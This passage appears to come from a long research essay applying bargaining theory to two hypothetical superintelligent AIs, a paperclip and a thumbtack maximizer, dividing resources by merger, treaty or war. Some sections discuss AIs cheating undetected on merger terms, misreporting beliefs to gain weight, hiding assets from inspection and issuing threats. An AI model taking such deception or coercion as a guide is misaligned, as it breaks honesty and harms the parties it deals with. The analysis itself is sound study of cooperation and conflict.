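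0.6 ln x + 0.4 ln(100 − x)

This is largest when 0.6/x equals 0.4/(100 − x), which gives x = 60. The weights match the shares only in this case. The usual paperclip maximizer has a linear goal, so applying Alexander's weights literally would leave the thumbtack AI with nothing.

The result is less extreme when there are several kinds of resources. Suppose A gets one point per paperclip and B gets one point per thumbtack. The successor would then use a resource for thumbtacks if the resource could yield more than one and a half times as many thumbtacks as paperclips. How much B got would depend on which resources the universe contained.

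Two agents with linear goals could avoid the problem by writing a 60-40 split into the successor's design. They could also draw lots, with a 60% chance that the successor would care only about paperclips. Before the draw, the expected value would be 60 units for A and 40 for B, although one of them would end up with nothing.

The weights also depend on how the agents measure utility, and the unit of utility is arbitrary. If A, whose goal is logarithmic, doubles all its utility numbers, it still wants the same things, but with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 the successor would now give it 75 units instead of 60. A weight of 60% is therefore meaningless until the agents fix a scale. They might set each agent's war payoff at 0 and its best possible outcome at 1, or first agree on a division and then work out which weights would produce it.

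So even if A's chance of winning a war should determine the terms, it doesn't follow that A's weight should be 0.6. Someone who argues for proportional terms has to say whether they mean proportional weights, resources or gains over war.

### Weights that change by prior agreement

The terms of an efficient merger may change after signing even though nobody renegotiates them. The economist John Harsanyi showed that when two parties hold the same beliefs, an agent that serves them both efficiently maximizes a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) proved that fixed weights are no longer efficient if the parties hold different beliefs and the agent will learn more over time.

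An efficient agent must then use each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that party. Whenever it observes something, it must also multiply each party's weight by the probability that party had given to the observation, so parties that predicted better gain weight relative to the others.

Suppose A and B start with equal weights, and A thought that a certain event had a 90% chance of happening while B thought it had a 50% chance. If the event happens, the weights are in the ratio

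0.5 × 0.9 : 0.5 × 0.5

which is about 64% for A and 36% for B. If it doesn't happen, the ratio is 0.5 × 0.1 to 0.5 × 0.5, and A's weight falls to about 17%. A loses more by being wrong than it gains by being right, because it was the more confident of the two.

A binding merger can include a bet between parties with different beliefs. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives an example in which Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Half a cake is worth 20 to each of them and a whole cake is worth 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both therefore prefer the bet, even though neither cares about the colour for its own sake.

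No robot with fixed weights can carry it out. Any weight for Alice between 1/3 and 2/3 leads to an even split, and a weight outside that range gives the same person the whole cake whatever its colour. With shifting weights, a red cake raises Alice's weight from 0.5 to 0.9, so she gets all of it. A change in weight affects the division only if it crosses one of those limits, so a large change can have no effect and a small one can change the division completely.

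The weights can shift a lot over time. Suppose A gives each of ten events a 90% chance, B gives each a 50% chance, and nine of them happen. A's weight then rises from 50% to more than 97%, and with logarithmic goals B would be left with less than 3 of the 100 units. Under a treaty, B would still be a separate agent with a strong motive to refuse to hand over the units. After a merger there is no B to refuse, so a binding merger can settle bets that could break a self-enforcing agreement.

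If the successor turned more and more resources into paperclips, it would be following a rule that both agents had agreed to beforehand because each expected to gain from it. An outsider might mistake this for a revision forced by A. The change depends on how accurately each agent predicts rather than how strong it is, so a weak agent that predicted well would gain influence relative to a powerful one that predicted badly.

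Two superintelligences might not disagree enough for this to matter much. Critch assumes that each party knows the other's beliefs and still sees no reason to change its own. Agents that had inspected each other's evidence might have few such disagreements left.

Critch also listed several problems his result leaves open. The result applies to any efficient policy, including one that serves one party and ignores the other, so it doesn't ensure that each party does at least as well as it would without a deal. It also gives the parties no reason to be honest. A might exaggerate how well it would do without a deal to get a higher starting weight, or misreport its beliefs.

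### If verification fails

The weakest part of the case for mergers is the assumption that each agent can tell what it is merging with. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that programs can read each other perfectly and leave imperfect reading to later work. Kalai and colleagues note that economists disagree about how much a commitment can achieve when the other side can't observe it.

Recent experiments give some idea of how well AI systems can read code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time. Models did worse on strategies that involved chance.

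Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had language-model agents write programs that read each other's code, and let them revise the programs after seeing their opponents' code. The agents reached approximate program equilibria. Only the agents told to deceive where it helped wrote programs that used feints, and these agents didn't do much better than their opponents.

Newer models would probably score higher, but the task was far easier than checking a merger. The programs were fairly short, and nobody had written the test strategies to fool the model reading them. A superintelligence's behaviour would presumably depend on an enormous neural network, which is much harder to interpret than ordinary code. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes that agents use language models as approximate interpreters of each other's policies. An approximate reading may be good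 enough for a repeated game, but the agents would have only one chance to get a merger right.

Partial knowledge of the other program can still make cooperation possible. Duclaux and colleagues modelled programs that receive only a probability distribution over the programs they might be facing. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency made more cooperation possible in equilibrium. With no transparency, the game was the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, where both players defect.

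Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, trained agents to propose actions and then decide whether to commit to the joint plan, which binds them only if they all commit. Mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma under these rules, and the agents learned to cooperate more than those trained with several other methods. But the simulated environment enforces the plan, so the agents don't have to verify each other's commitments. A and B would have no such enforcement unless they built it.

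They might build it with secure hardware. Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, discuss chips that can prove to outsiders which code they are running. Such chips could also let an agent commit to forget what it has learned. This would help during an inspection, since an AI that reveals its design may also reveal how to defeat it. A and B could each examine the other and delete the results if talks failed. However, researchers have extracted information from this hardware by measuring its timing and patterns of memory use. Schlegel and Sun also point out that commitments based on code become unreliable when agents can't inspect all of it, or can change it after the inspection.

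Inspecting an agent's code wouldn't necessarily reveal hidden factories or weapons either, and the agent may be reluctant to disclose them to a rival that could exploit the information. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* considers agents that reveal private information only if the other side's commitments meet some condition. In some cases, these agents can reach efficient agreements that they couldn't reach if they could only reveal information unconditionally.

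The risk of being cheated also affects which terms the agents would accept. Suppose each thinks there is a chance q that the other will cheat without being caught and take everything. If A's agreed share is x, the merger is worth (1 − q)x to A, and A will sign only if this is at least the 48 units it expects from war. B will sign only if (1 − q)(100 − x) is at least 32.

| Chance of undetected cheating | Least that A would accept | Most that B would let A have |
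|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48 | 68 |
| 5% | 50.5 | 66.3 |
| 10% | 53.3 | 64.4 |
| 20% | 60 | 60 |

The range of splits that both agents would accept narrows as the risk grows. A rejects an equal split once the risk is above 4%, because A gains so little from it. Both accept the Nash solution of 58-42 until the risk reaches about 17%. At 20%, which is also the fraction of resources that war would destroy, they would both accept only 60-40, and above that no merger is acceptable to both.

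Proportional terms therefore remain acceptable under more distrust than any others, whatever the odds of war and the damage it would do. This is a better argument for them than the prospect of renegotiation because it applies when the agents sign, even if neither makes later demands. But it assumes that payoffs are linear, both agents face the same risk, and a cheated agent loses everything. If B were easier to inspect than A, B would face the greater risk and would need better terms to compensate. And if the agents could verify each other almost perfectly, an equal split would remain acceptable.

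The agents could reduce the danger by merging in stages, or by keeping some weapons until they trusted the successor. But as long as A and B both exist and can still fight, they have a treaty and not a complete merger, and either could reopen the terms if its share fell below what it expected to gain by fighting.

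## The view that threats should not count

The views so far all let the prospect of conflict influence the terms, if only by setting the least that each party will accept. But the philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by agreement* (1986) that rational bargaining has to start from a position in which nobody has gained by making someone else worse off. He thought it rational to keep such bargains and irrational to keep those shaped by coercion. If he was right, the terms most likely to collapse are the ones that reflect one side's power to hurt the other, which is the opposite of what the argument from renegotiation concludes.

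Some writers on AI have since reached a similar conclusion from decision theory, the study of how agents should choose. They argue that others have no reason to threaten an agent known not to give in to threats.

### The masters and the slaves

Gauthier told a parable about a society in which masters use chains and guards to make slaves work. The guards are expensive and the slaves suffer, so both sides seem to gain from a deal in which the slaves keep serving voluntarily and the masters remove the chains and treat them better. But once the chains and guards are gone, the slaves leave.

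The slaves had reason to accept the deal because it was better than being chained, but that reason disappeared once nobody could chain them. Gauthier made the same point about theft in a passage quoted in *24. Morals by Agreement* (2009), a blog post about his book. If you seize what I have produced and then offer me a deal, he wrote, "I may be compelled to accept, but I will not voluntarily comply".

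In the usual argument from renegotiation, the paperclip AI (A) overturns an equal split because it is stronger. Gauthier's parable suggests that the thumbtack AI (B) might overturn a 58-42 split, because B gave up the extra eight units only to avoid a war and would stop handing them over if A later disarmed.

The obvious reply is that the masters could keep the chains. Suppose a master gets five units from slavery after paying his guards, and the slave gets two. Under the deal, the master gets six and the slave four. If the slave then leaves, he gets seven and the master gets one. As Torek (1994) explains in *Liberties, Not Rights*, Gauthier dismissed the threat of a return to conflict because a return would benefit nobody. That is true while both keep the deal, since the master prefers six units to five. But once the slave has left, the master would gain four units by recapturing him. A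 slave who foresees this will keep giving the master at least five. The parable therefore works only if disarming is hard to reverse. If the freed slave could hide or arm himself, so that the master had to spend more than four extra units to recapture him, the master would let him go.

*Exchanges with and without the sword* (Meadowcroft, 2023) recounts Buchanan's 1988 reply to Gauthier. Buchanan placed the coercion in the anarchy before the contract, and held that the contract makes the master's earlier advantage permanent. If the master's presence makes it impossible for the slave to live independently, Buchanan saw no realistic alternative against which to call the contract coercive. He meant this to explain slavery, which he considered plainly unfair. Meadowcroft objects that Buchanan also wanted reforms to have the consent of everyone whose rights they affected, so slaves could leave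 only if their owners agreed. Meadowcroft would add a right of exit, to distinguish agreements that people would keep if they were free to leave from those that only force sustains.

Buchanan and Gauthier disagree about which terms last partly because Buchanan's master keeps his advantage, while Gauthier's gives it up. A complete merger is closer to Buchanan's case, because it makes A's advantage permanent and B no longer exists to walk away. Gauthier's argument applies better to treaties that need B's continued cooperation.

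Terms that reward coercion can also last after the coercion ends if someone other than the victims pays for them. When Britain abolished slavery in its territories in 1833, the government compensated the slaveowners, and Meadowcroft notes that the money is still a source of inherited wealth. But taxpayers paid the compensation, so the case doesn't show that victims would voluntarily keep such a bargain.

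### A baseline without coercion

Gauthier rejected both Buchanan's natural distribution and Nash's threat point as starting points for bargaining. He replaced them with the Lockean proviso, named after John Locke's condition that people who take land from the common stock leave "enough, and as good" for others. Under Gauthier's version, nobody may improve his position through dealings that make another person worse off. Gains and losses are measured against how each person would fare if the other were absent.

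If you seize a crop I have grown, you violate the proviso, because you gain from my presence and I lose from yours. If you live upstream and dump waste in the river I use, and we have no other dealings, you don't violate it, because you would be just as well off if I weren't there, even though you have harmed me.

The choice of baseline can change the terms considerably. Suppose A and B could each produce 40 units alone, or 100 together. If they raided each other, A would end up with 40 and B with 20. Starting from the raids, the Nash solution gives A 60 units and B 40, so B gets only what it could have produced if A had left it alone. Starting from the proviso's baseline, the split is 50-50. Gauthier's own bargaining rule gives the same results here. Lehning's *Right Constraints?* quotes Gauthier's view that fair procedures lead to an impartial outcome only from an impartial starting position.

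Gauthier also had a more practical reason for ignoring the raids. If B paid A to stop, others would learn that it is worth raiding someone before negotiating with them. However, he thought self-interested people would accept the proviso only as far as they expected to gain from cooperation. An AI that could do nearly as well without cooperating with its rival would have little reason to accept the proviso.

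Torek argues that the proviso also protects less than Gauthier thought. In one of Buchanan's examples, a scarce good falls from the sky onto two people, and Gauthier would let each keep what lands on him. But if one of them were absent, his portion would fall on the ground and the other could pick it up. So taking the other person's portion leaves someone no better off than he would be alone, and the proviso doesn't forbid it.

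This is a serious problem for A and B, who are dividing a universe that neither of them made. If B didn't exist, A could take all 100 units, so on Torek's reading, A could take B's share without gaining anything from B's presence. The proviso might protect factories that B had built, but it gives no baseline for dividing unclaimed galaxies.

With three or more parties, a baseline without threats can rule out a stable agreement. Treutlein studied cooperation among agents too far apart to communicate, and considered a disagreement point at which each pursues its own goals. Two agents may cooperate in a way that leaves a third worse off than if nobody had cooperated. He showed that sometimes no agreement both improves on this disagreement point and gives every subgroup a reason to stay. He considered this a strong argument against using that disagreement point.

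### Refusing to give in

The argument from decision theory needs no theory of property. Suppose A and B have an equal split, and A threatens war unless B accepts 58-42. If B gives in, A gains eight units. If B refuses and A carries out the threat, A gets the 48 units it expects from war, two fewer than before. The threat is worth making only if B gives in with a probability above

2 / (2 + 8) = 20%

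If A can see that B will always refuse, A has no reason to make the threat. Such threats are easier to deter when war is more destructive. If war would destroy half of the resources, Nash's theory would give A only 55 units, a gain of five, while A would lose 20 by fighting. A would therefore need to be more than 80% sure that B would give in for the threat to be worth making.

Refusing hurts B more than it hurts A. Once A has bound itself to fight, B does ten units better by giving in. An agent that always chose the better option would give in, and A could predict that. B therefore needs either to commit itself to refusing beforehand or to follow a decision theory on which a rational agent keeps to the policy it would have chosen in advance, even when breaking it would now leave the agent better off.

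Refusal undermines the drift and single-division claims but not the minimum claim. If A held only 45 units, it would fight even if it expected B to refuse any concession.

### Answering an unfair demand

Flat refusal is wasteful when the other party has a different idea of fairness and isn't trying to extort anything. As a compromise, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, suggests that an agent should accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would have under the fair one.

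In his example, you are one of two programs playing four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. You would each get 12 by always cooperating and 8 by always defecting. The other program thinks you should get 11 and it should get 13. You should refuse that, but you could accept a split where you get 10 and it gets 11. You both do better than 8, and the other program gets less than the 12 it would have had on your terms, so it gains nothing by holding a different view of the split.

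A later version of the idea uses chance. Suppose that A and B are dividing 100 units and get nothing if they fail to agree. B thinks 50-50 is fair, but A demands 60. B accepts with a probability just under 5/6. A then expects just under

60 × 5/6 = 50

so it would have done slightly better by asking for half. B expects about 33 units, whereas it would get nothing by always refusing. If A demanded 80, B would accept with a probability just under 5/8. In general, B accepts with a probability just below A's fair share divided by its demand.

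Yudkowsky noted that an agent also has to allow for the other side's alternatives, which changes the answer drastically for A and B. If talks fail and they go to war, A still gets 48 units. When B accepts a demand for 60 with probability p, A expects 48 + 12p. To keep this below 50, B must accept less than one-sixth of the time and otherwise go to war. B would then expect only about 33 units, barely more than the 32 it gets from war. Although A's military strength no longer affects what B considers fair, it greatly increases how much B must give up to defend that split.

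The method also depends on a definition of fairness that it doesn't supply. *Cooperative Oracles* formalizes Yudkowsky's proposal by giving each player a set of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited, but the players' sets may conflict. If A believed that shares should match the odds of winning a war, it could regard 60-40 as fair and see B's demand for half as an attempt to exploit it.

Stuart Armstrong, another AI researcher, proposed giving each player what the other considers that player's fair share. If A thinks 60-40 is fair and B thinks 50-50 is, A gets 50 and B gets 40. Ten units go to waste, but B does better than the 33 it would get by randomizing, and A does no worse. But A's claim affects only B's payoff, so A could declare that 90-10 was fair, still get 50, and leave B with 10. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that this would let a player threaten its opponent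 without reducing its own payoff. Yudkowsky's rule wastes more, but it gives A a reason to moderate its claims.

### The ROSE value

In a 2022 series of posts on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer Diffractor tried to find a division that threats couldn't shift. One post, *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, starts from the coco value, under which each side can increase its own payoff by finding better ways to hurt the other. Diffractor eventually proposed the ROSE value (random-order surplus extraction) as an alternative.

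For two agents who can pay each other, the calculation imagines that one of them moves first. Suppose it is A. A chooses an action and expects B to respond in its own interest. But A can pay B just enough to choose the response that gives the largest joint payoff instead. The most that A can secure in this way is

S(A) = the largest value, over A's actions, of (best joint payoff − most B could get for itself)

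B then proposes the best joint plan available to them, gives A the amount S(A) and keeps the rest. The same calculation with B moving first gives S(B). The ROSE value is the average of the two results, so if M is the most they can produce together, the payoffs are

A: M/2 + (S(A) − S(B))/2

B: M/2 − (S(A) − S(B))/2

Suppose the agents get 50 each if both cooperate and 30 each otherwise. If A moves first and cooperates, the best joint payoff is 100 and the most B could get is 50, so S(A) is 50. S(B) is also 50, and they split the 100 units equally. Now suppose A has a button that destroys 15 units of B's payoff at no cost to A. If A cooperates and presses the button, the best joint payoff and the most B could get both fall by 15, to 85 and 35, so S(A) is still 50. When B moves first, A gains nothing by pressing the button. The split therefore stays at 50-50, whereas the coco value would give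 A 57.5.

Diffractor proved that adding buttons like this never changes the ROSE value, and that every agent gets at least as much as it could guarantee itself. The tradeoff is that the ROSE value, unlike the coco value, violates the axiom that an extra option never hurts its owner.

War still matters under the ROSE value because it limits how much each side can demand. Suppose A and B bargain over the 100 units and either can walk away and fight. If A moves first, it can demand 68 units and leave B with its war payoff of 32. If B moves first, it can demand 52 and leave A with its war payoff of 48. The average gives A 58 and B 42, the same as the Nash solution.

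The disagreement outcome stops affecting the split once it is too bad to limit what each agent can demand when it moves first. If failed talks gave both agents nothing, each could demand all 100 units when it moved first, so the split would be 50-50. If A then acquired a weapon that could push B's payoff from failed talks down to −20, the split would stay at 50-50, because A could already demand everything. The Nash solution, however, would move to 60-40 in A's favor.

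Diffractor acknowledged that conditional threats can still benefit the agent that makes them. A might build a weapon that hurts B only if B disobeys, so B's payoff from obeying would not change. A's gain from such a threat depends on how much A benefits from B's obedience, not on how much the weapon would hurt B. If both agents could make such threats perfectly, the result would be close to a coin toss over who got its way. It is also unclear whether a ROSE solution always exists when agents can't pay each other, and some bargaining problems have several ROSE solutions.

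### Threats and ordinary refusals

Anyone who wants to ignore threats has to distinguish them from ordinary refusals to trade. In Kalai and Kalai's example, one player can give up $1 so that the other gains $101, and the coco value gives each player $50. Under the ROSE value, the giver gets almost nothing, because on its own it would do nothing and get zero. The other player only has to cover its $1 cost and add a cent. One reader objected that, by this reasoning, a baker would have to accept a cent for a loaf he would otherwise throw away, and asked how he could make a profit.

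The baker could agree on a price before he baked the bread. Alternatively, if whichever player moved first could commit to a price, the giver would ask for the whole gain when it moved first and get nothing when it moved second, so each would again average $50. The result depends on whether holding out for a price is a legitimate move or a threat that should be ignored.

By Gauthier's test, an agent coerces another if it leaves the other worse off than if the agent didn't exist. An AI that bombs its rival's factories is therefore coercing it, but a baker who keeps his bread isn't coercing his customer. By a different test, an act is a threat if the agent wouldn't do it when it couldn't influence the other's choice. The baker's refusal then looks like a threat, because he would rather sell the bread for a cent than throw it away. A war that A starts because it holds only 45 units doesn't look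 like a threat, since A would fight anyway, but it would still be coercive by Gauthier's test if A destroyed factories that B had built.

Each test can therefore count as a threat something that the other does not, and two AIs could each sincerely claim to be resisting blackmail while applying different tests. The line is hard to draw even for people. Meadowcroft describes how Buchanan compared slavery with compulsory taxation in a democracy, because neither offers a practical way out.

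### Races to commit first

A policy of refusal deters only agents that learn of it before they commit. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo described this problem in terms of what he named commitment races. An agent that discovers its rival has already made a binding demand may do best to give in, so each agent has a reason to commit early, perhaps before it has thought carefully or learned much about the other. If both do so, their demands may be incompatible.

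Refusing to give in to threats doesn't necessarily prevent conflict, because refusal is also a commitment. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. If both reason that swerving would reward the other's threat to go straight, neither swerves and they crash.

Defenders of refusal reply that if agents ignored commitments made to exploit them, committing first would gain nothing. Advanced agents would understand this and have no reason to race to commit. This argument works if agents can recognize each other's policies and largely agree about what is fair. It is less reassuring if they have to commit before they meet. Suppose A expects a quarter of its possible rivals to give in to a demand for 58 units and the rest to refuse. By making the demand, A would gain eight units in a quarter of cases and lose two in the others, an average gain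 of half a unit. A would therefore commit, and a rival that always refused would end up at war because A had expected some others to give in.

### Making failed bargaining less harmful

Refusals and hasty commitments can both end in war, so the parties might try to make war less destructive without changing how they bargain. The computer scientists Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed this idea for people who delegate a negotiation to representatives. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in the representatives' instructions that leaves everyone at least as well off as under the old instructions, however the representatives would have behaved, so nobody needs to estimate how likely the talks are to fail.

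A and B might tell their representatives to settle failed talks with a lottery that has the same odds as the war but destroys nothing. But A would then expect 60 units from failure, more than it would get from a 50-50 or 58-42 agreement, so it would want the talks to fail. To avoid this, A's representative has to bargain as if failure were still worth only 48 units. The talks then fail exactly when they would have failed before, but each failure does less harm.

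The guarantee depends on representatives treating the new situation as they would have treated the old one. B would have to verify that A's representative ignored the better consequences of failure. Otherwise B might face tougher demands than before.

A related proposal, called a surrogate goal, applies the idea to threats. B might give its representative a strong wish to protect something worthless, so that A would threaten that instead of B's factories. If A carried out the threat, B would lose nothing it cared about. The substitute has to be just as useful a target for A, or A will keep threatening the factories. If the substitute were easier to threaten, B might face more threats and make more concessions.

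The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, published a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements in April 2026. Even an ideal safe Pareto improvement wouldn't stop threats from influencing the terms. If A's threat would have won it a 58-42 split under the representatives' old instructions, the representatives would still agree on 58-42 under the new ones.

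## What happens when talks fail

In the war between the paperclip AI (A) and the thumbtack AI (B), Powell's model leaves an equal split unchanged, while Nash's theory with threats changes it to 58-42. Both use the same odds and damage, but the results differ because the two rest on different assumptions about what A and B do while they have no agreement.

When talks fail, one agent might leave for good, for instance by starting a war that settles the dispute. Both might wait, living on whatever they have while they exchange offers. Or they might harm each other while they keep talking, as a union does when it strikes. How much a strong agent gains from its strength depends on which of these it can do.

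### Taking turns to make offers

In the game Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, two players take turns proposing how to divide a prize, say 100 units. A player who refuses an offer makes a counteroffer in the next round. Neither gets anything until they agree, and neither can bind itself to an offer. As in a repeated game, a unit received one round later is worth δ times as much as a unit now. The game, which Powell later extended, has no option of war.

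If both are equally patient and the proposer gets x, the other player could refuse, become the proposer in the next round and get x then. That is worth δx now, so the proposer has to offer δx and has no reason to offer more:

100 − x = δx, which gives x = 100/(1 + δ)

The players agree in the first round. When δ is 0.9, the proposer gets 52.6 units, and when δ is 0.99, the proposer gets 50.25. As the rounds get shorter, the advantage of going first shrinks and the split approaches 50-50.

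No other subgame-perfect equilibrium exists. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) gives a short proof by Avner Shaked and John Sutton. Let M be the most that a proposer can get in any equilibrium and m the least. A player who refuses an offer can expect at most δM, so m is at least 100 − δM. The same player can expect at least δm, so M is at most 100 − δm. Therefore M − m is at most δ(M − m), and because δ is less than 1, M must equal m.

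The more patient player gets a larger share. When rounds are very short, the players' shares are inversely proportional to their discount rates. If A discounts the future at 4% a year and B at 6%, A gets 60 of the 100 units, even if neither can harm the other. The split also depends on the form of impatience. Suppose A makes the first offer, and each player loses a fixed number of units per round of delay instead of a fraction of its share. If A loses slightly less per round than B, A gets all 100 units. If A loses two units per round and B loses one, A gets only one unit.

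The result also fails in some cases that could arise between AIs. With three players, any division can be an equilibrium if δ is at least 1/2. With two players who can divide the prize only into whole units, any division can be an equilibrium if δ is above 0.99, because a player then loses less by waiting a round than by making the smallest possible concession. Binmore and colleagues thought this was usually not a problem in practice. But two AIs that exchanged offers every microsecond would lose almost nothing by waiting a round, so even very small units might cause the problem.

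Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, related this game to the Nash solution by comparing two reasons for settling, impatience and the risk that talks will break down after any refusal. As either reason becomes very weak, the equilibrium approaches the Nash solution, provided the right disagreement point is used. That point is what the players get while they wait if they are impatient, or what they would get after a breakdown if they fear one.

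The model with breakdowns shows where Nash's product comes from. Let p be the chance that a refusal ends the talks. A responder must be offered 1 − p times the gain over breakdown that it would get as the proposer. Going from A's proposal to B's therefore multiplies A's gain by 1 − p and divides B's gain by the same factor, so the product of their gains is unchanged. Since the two proposals are different divisions with the same product, they must lie on either side of the division that maximizes it, and they converge on that division as p shrinks.

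### An exit matters only if someone would use it

Now suppose that A can leave for good right after refusing any offer. It would then collect 40 units elsewhere, and B would get nothing. If the players are patient, A can expect about 50 units by staying, which is more than it would get by leaving. B can therefore ignore any threat to leave, and the split stays at 50-50.

If A could get 60 units elsewhere, it would leave rather than accept 50. B then has to offer 60, but no more, because A can't do better by leaving. Under the outside-option principle, an exit changes the terms only if it is worth more than the agent would otherwise get from the deal, and it raises the agent's share only to the value of the exit.

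Economists often used to treat outside options as disagreement payoffs in the Nash solution. This gives A its exit payoff plus half of whatever is left, which is a much better deal:

| Value of A's exit | Split under the outside-option principle | Split with the exit as A's disagreement payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50-50 | 50-50 |
| 20 | 50-50 | 60-40 |
| 40 | 50-50 | 70-30 |
| 60 | 60-40 | 80-20 |
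| 80 | 80-20 | 90-10 |

*An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) compared the two methods' predictions with the deals people made. The prediction that an outside option matters only if a bargainer would otherwise leave performed well against the conventional one. The bargainers were people, not superintelligences, but the result is still notable because people might have been expected to feel that a good outside option entitled them to more, whether or not they would have used it.

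### War as an exit

War is worth 48 units to A and 32 to B. If it is a final exit and both would otherwise get about 50 by bargaining, neither would start one. The equal split stands. If war is the disagreement point, A gets 58 units. The difference persists as A becomes stronger:

| A's chance of victory | War's value to A | Split if war is an exit | Split if war is the disagreement point |
|---|---|---|---|
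| 50% | 40 | 50-50 | 50-50 |
| 60% | 48 | 50-50 | 58-42 |
| 70% | 56 | 56-44 | 66-34 |
| 80% | 64 | 64-36 | 74-26 |
| 90% | 72 | 72-28 | 82-18 |

Treating war as an exit supports only the minimum claim. A's military strength has no effect on the split until its chance of victory passes 62.5%, and above that A gets exactly its war payoff. The split matches the odds of victory only when those odds are even.

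This assumes that A and B get nothing, or equal amounts, while they wait. If A could use 30 units during a stand-off and B only 10, the disagreement point would be (30, 10) and the split would be 60-40. War would still be irrelevant. The split here depends on how well each agent does without a deal, which may have little to do with how well it fights. If A and B already have a treaty that wastes nothing and stays in force while they talk, neither loses anything by waiting, so B can refuse to renegotiate for as long as it likes.

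In Buchanan's example of a contract that drifts, B's threat to leave isn't credible, because B already has seven units and would get only six in anarchy. A's willingness to concede two units makes more sense if B can stay in the community and break some of the rules, which is more like a strike than an exit.

The outside-option principle also depends on when a player can leave. In the version above, a player can leave only after hearing an offer from the other side, so the other side always has a chance to save the talks. In 1987, Shaked changed this by letting a player leave after its own offer was refused. He had in mind markets where traders quickly make binding deals by telephone. A player can then present an offer as final, and Shaked found some equilibria in which the other player believes this and others in which it doesn't.

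One might expect AIs to make fast, binding deals. Suppose that A or B can attack as soon as the other refuses its offer, and that both expect every offer to be final. A can then demand 68 units, leaving B with the 32 it would get from war. If B refuses and A doesn't attack, B makes the next offer and leaves A with 48. A would get the same 48 sooner by going to war, so it attacks. The same reasoning makes B's final offers credible when B goes first. Whoever makes the first offer therefore gets everything saved by avoiding war, and the split is 68-32 if A goes first or 48-52 if B does. But 50-50 is still an equilibrium too, because A won't attack for 48 if it expects to get about 50 by continuing to bargain.

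Binmore and colleagues also found it worrying that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten had reached very different conclusions about outside options from a somewhat different model.

### Wars that nobody chooses

War might also break out by accident while A and B are still talking. If both discount the future at a rate r, and war breaks out at a rate λ for as long as they have no agreement, the formula that Binmore and colleagues give for combining impatience with the risk of breakdown makes A's share

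50 + 8 × λ/(λ + r)

Suppose the discount rate r is 5% a year. A gets 51.3 units if the risk of war is 1% a year, 54 if it is 5%, and 56.4 if it is 20%. When the risk of war is much greater than the discount rate, A gets close to 58, which is what it would get if war were the disagreement point.

The risk of accidental war is a better reason for terms that reflect power than A's threat to walk away, because A doesn't have to choose a war that it would regret. This reason applies most strongly to very patient agents. A superintelligence that expected to exist for billions of years might hardly discount the future, so even a small risk of accidental war could be the main reason to avoid delay. A would then benefit from keeping its weapons on a hair trigger, and B would benefit from making accidents less likely.

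The argument applies more easily to a first agreement than to renegotiation. If A and B are at peace under a 50-50 treaty, and A's request for better terms doesn't make war more likely, then B runs no extra risk by refusing unless A creates that risk itself.

In *Back to Bargaining Basics*, Rasmusen (2020) makes the risk that talks fail depend on how tough each party chooses to be. A tougher party gets a larger share if the talks succeed but makes them more likely to fail. In his first example, the shares are proportional to toughness, the chance of failure is the sum of the two toughness levels divided by 12, and failure leaves both with nothing. Each party chooses a toughness of 3, so they split the prize equally if the talks succeed, but the talks fail half the time. A different formula for the chance of failure can make failure very rare without changing the split.

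The shares are equal in this model because a party with a larger share has more to lose from a breakdown, and so has a reason to be less tough. If a breakdown leads to war, A would lose only two units relative to an equal split, while B would lose 18. With the war payoffs in place of zero, the same formulas give A about 57 units when the talks succeed. But the talks would fail five times out of six, because both parties bargain harder when failure is less bad.

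### Strikes and blockades

In a strike, by contrast, one side chooses to make delay costly and can stop at any time. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* points out that neither of the traditional theories covers strikes well, because bargaining models leave out the choices parties make while they disagree, and repeated games leave out the possibility of a binding agreement that would end the dispute.

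*Striking for a Bargain Between Two Completely Informed Agents* (Fernandez and Glazer, 1989) models a union and a firm negotiating a new wage. In each period without an agreement, the union decides whether to strike. *A letter to the editor on wage bargaining* (Haller and Holden, 1990) studies a similar model. Both models have many equilibria, even though the union and the firm are rational and know everything about each other.

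Suppose the firm earns 100 units a week, and the old contract pays the workers 40 and leaves 60 for the firm. If the workers keep working during the talks, the old terms continue. If they strike, both sides get nothing that week. Offers are frequent, and both sides are equally patient. At least three wages are then possible:

| What the union does without a deal | New wage |
|---|---|
| Never strikes | 40 |
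| Strikes every week | about 50 |
| Strikes only when the firm has refused the union's offer | about 70 |

If the union never strikes, the firm has no reason to pay more than it does now. If the union always strikes, neither side earns anything while they bargain, as in Rubinstein's original game, and they split the revenue equally. The union does best by striking only when the firm refuses an offer. The firm then loses a week's revenue each time it refuses, while the union can refuse offers and its members go on earning 40.

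A strike costs the workers 40 units a week, and nothing binds the union to its threat to strike. Carrying out the threat is still in the union's interest, because if it fails to strike when it should, both sides will conclude that it never will, and the wage will stay at 40 for good.

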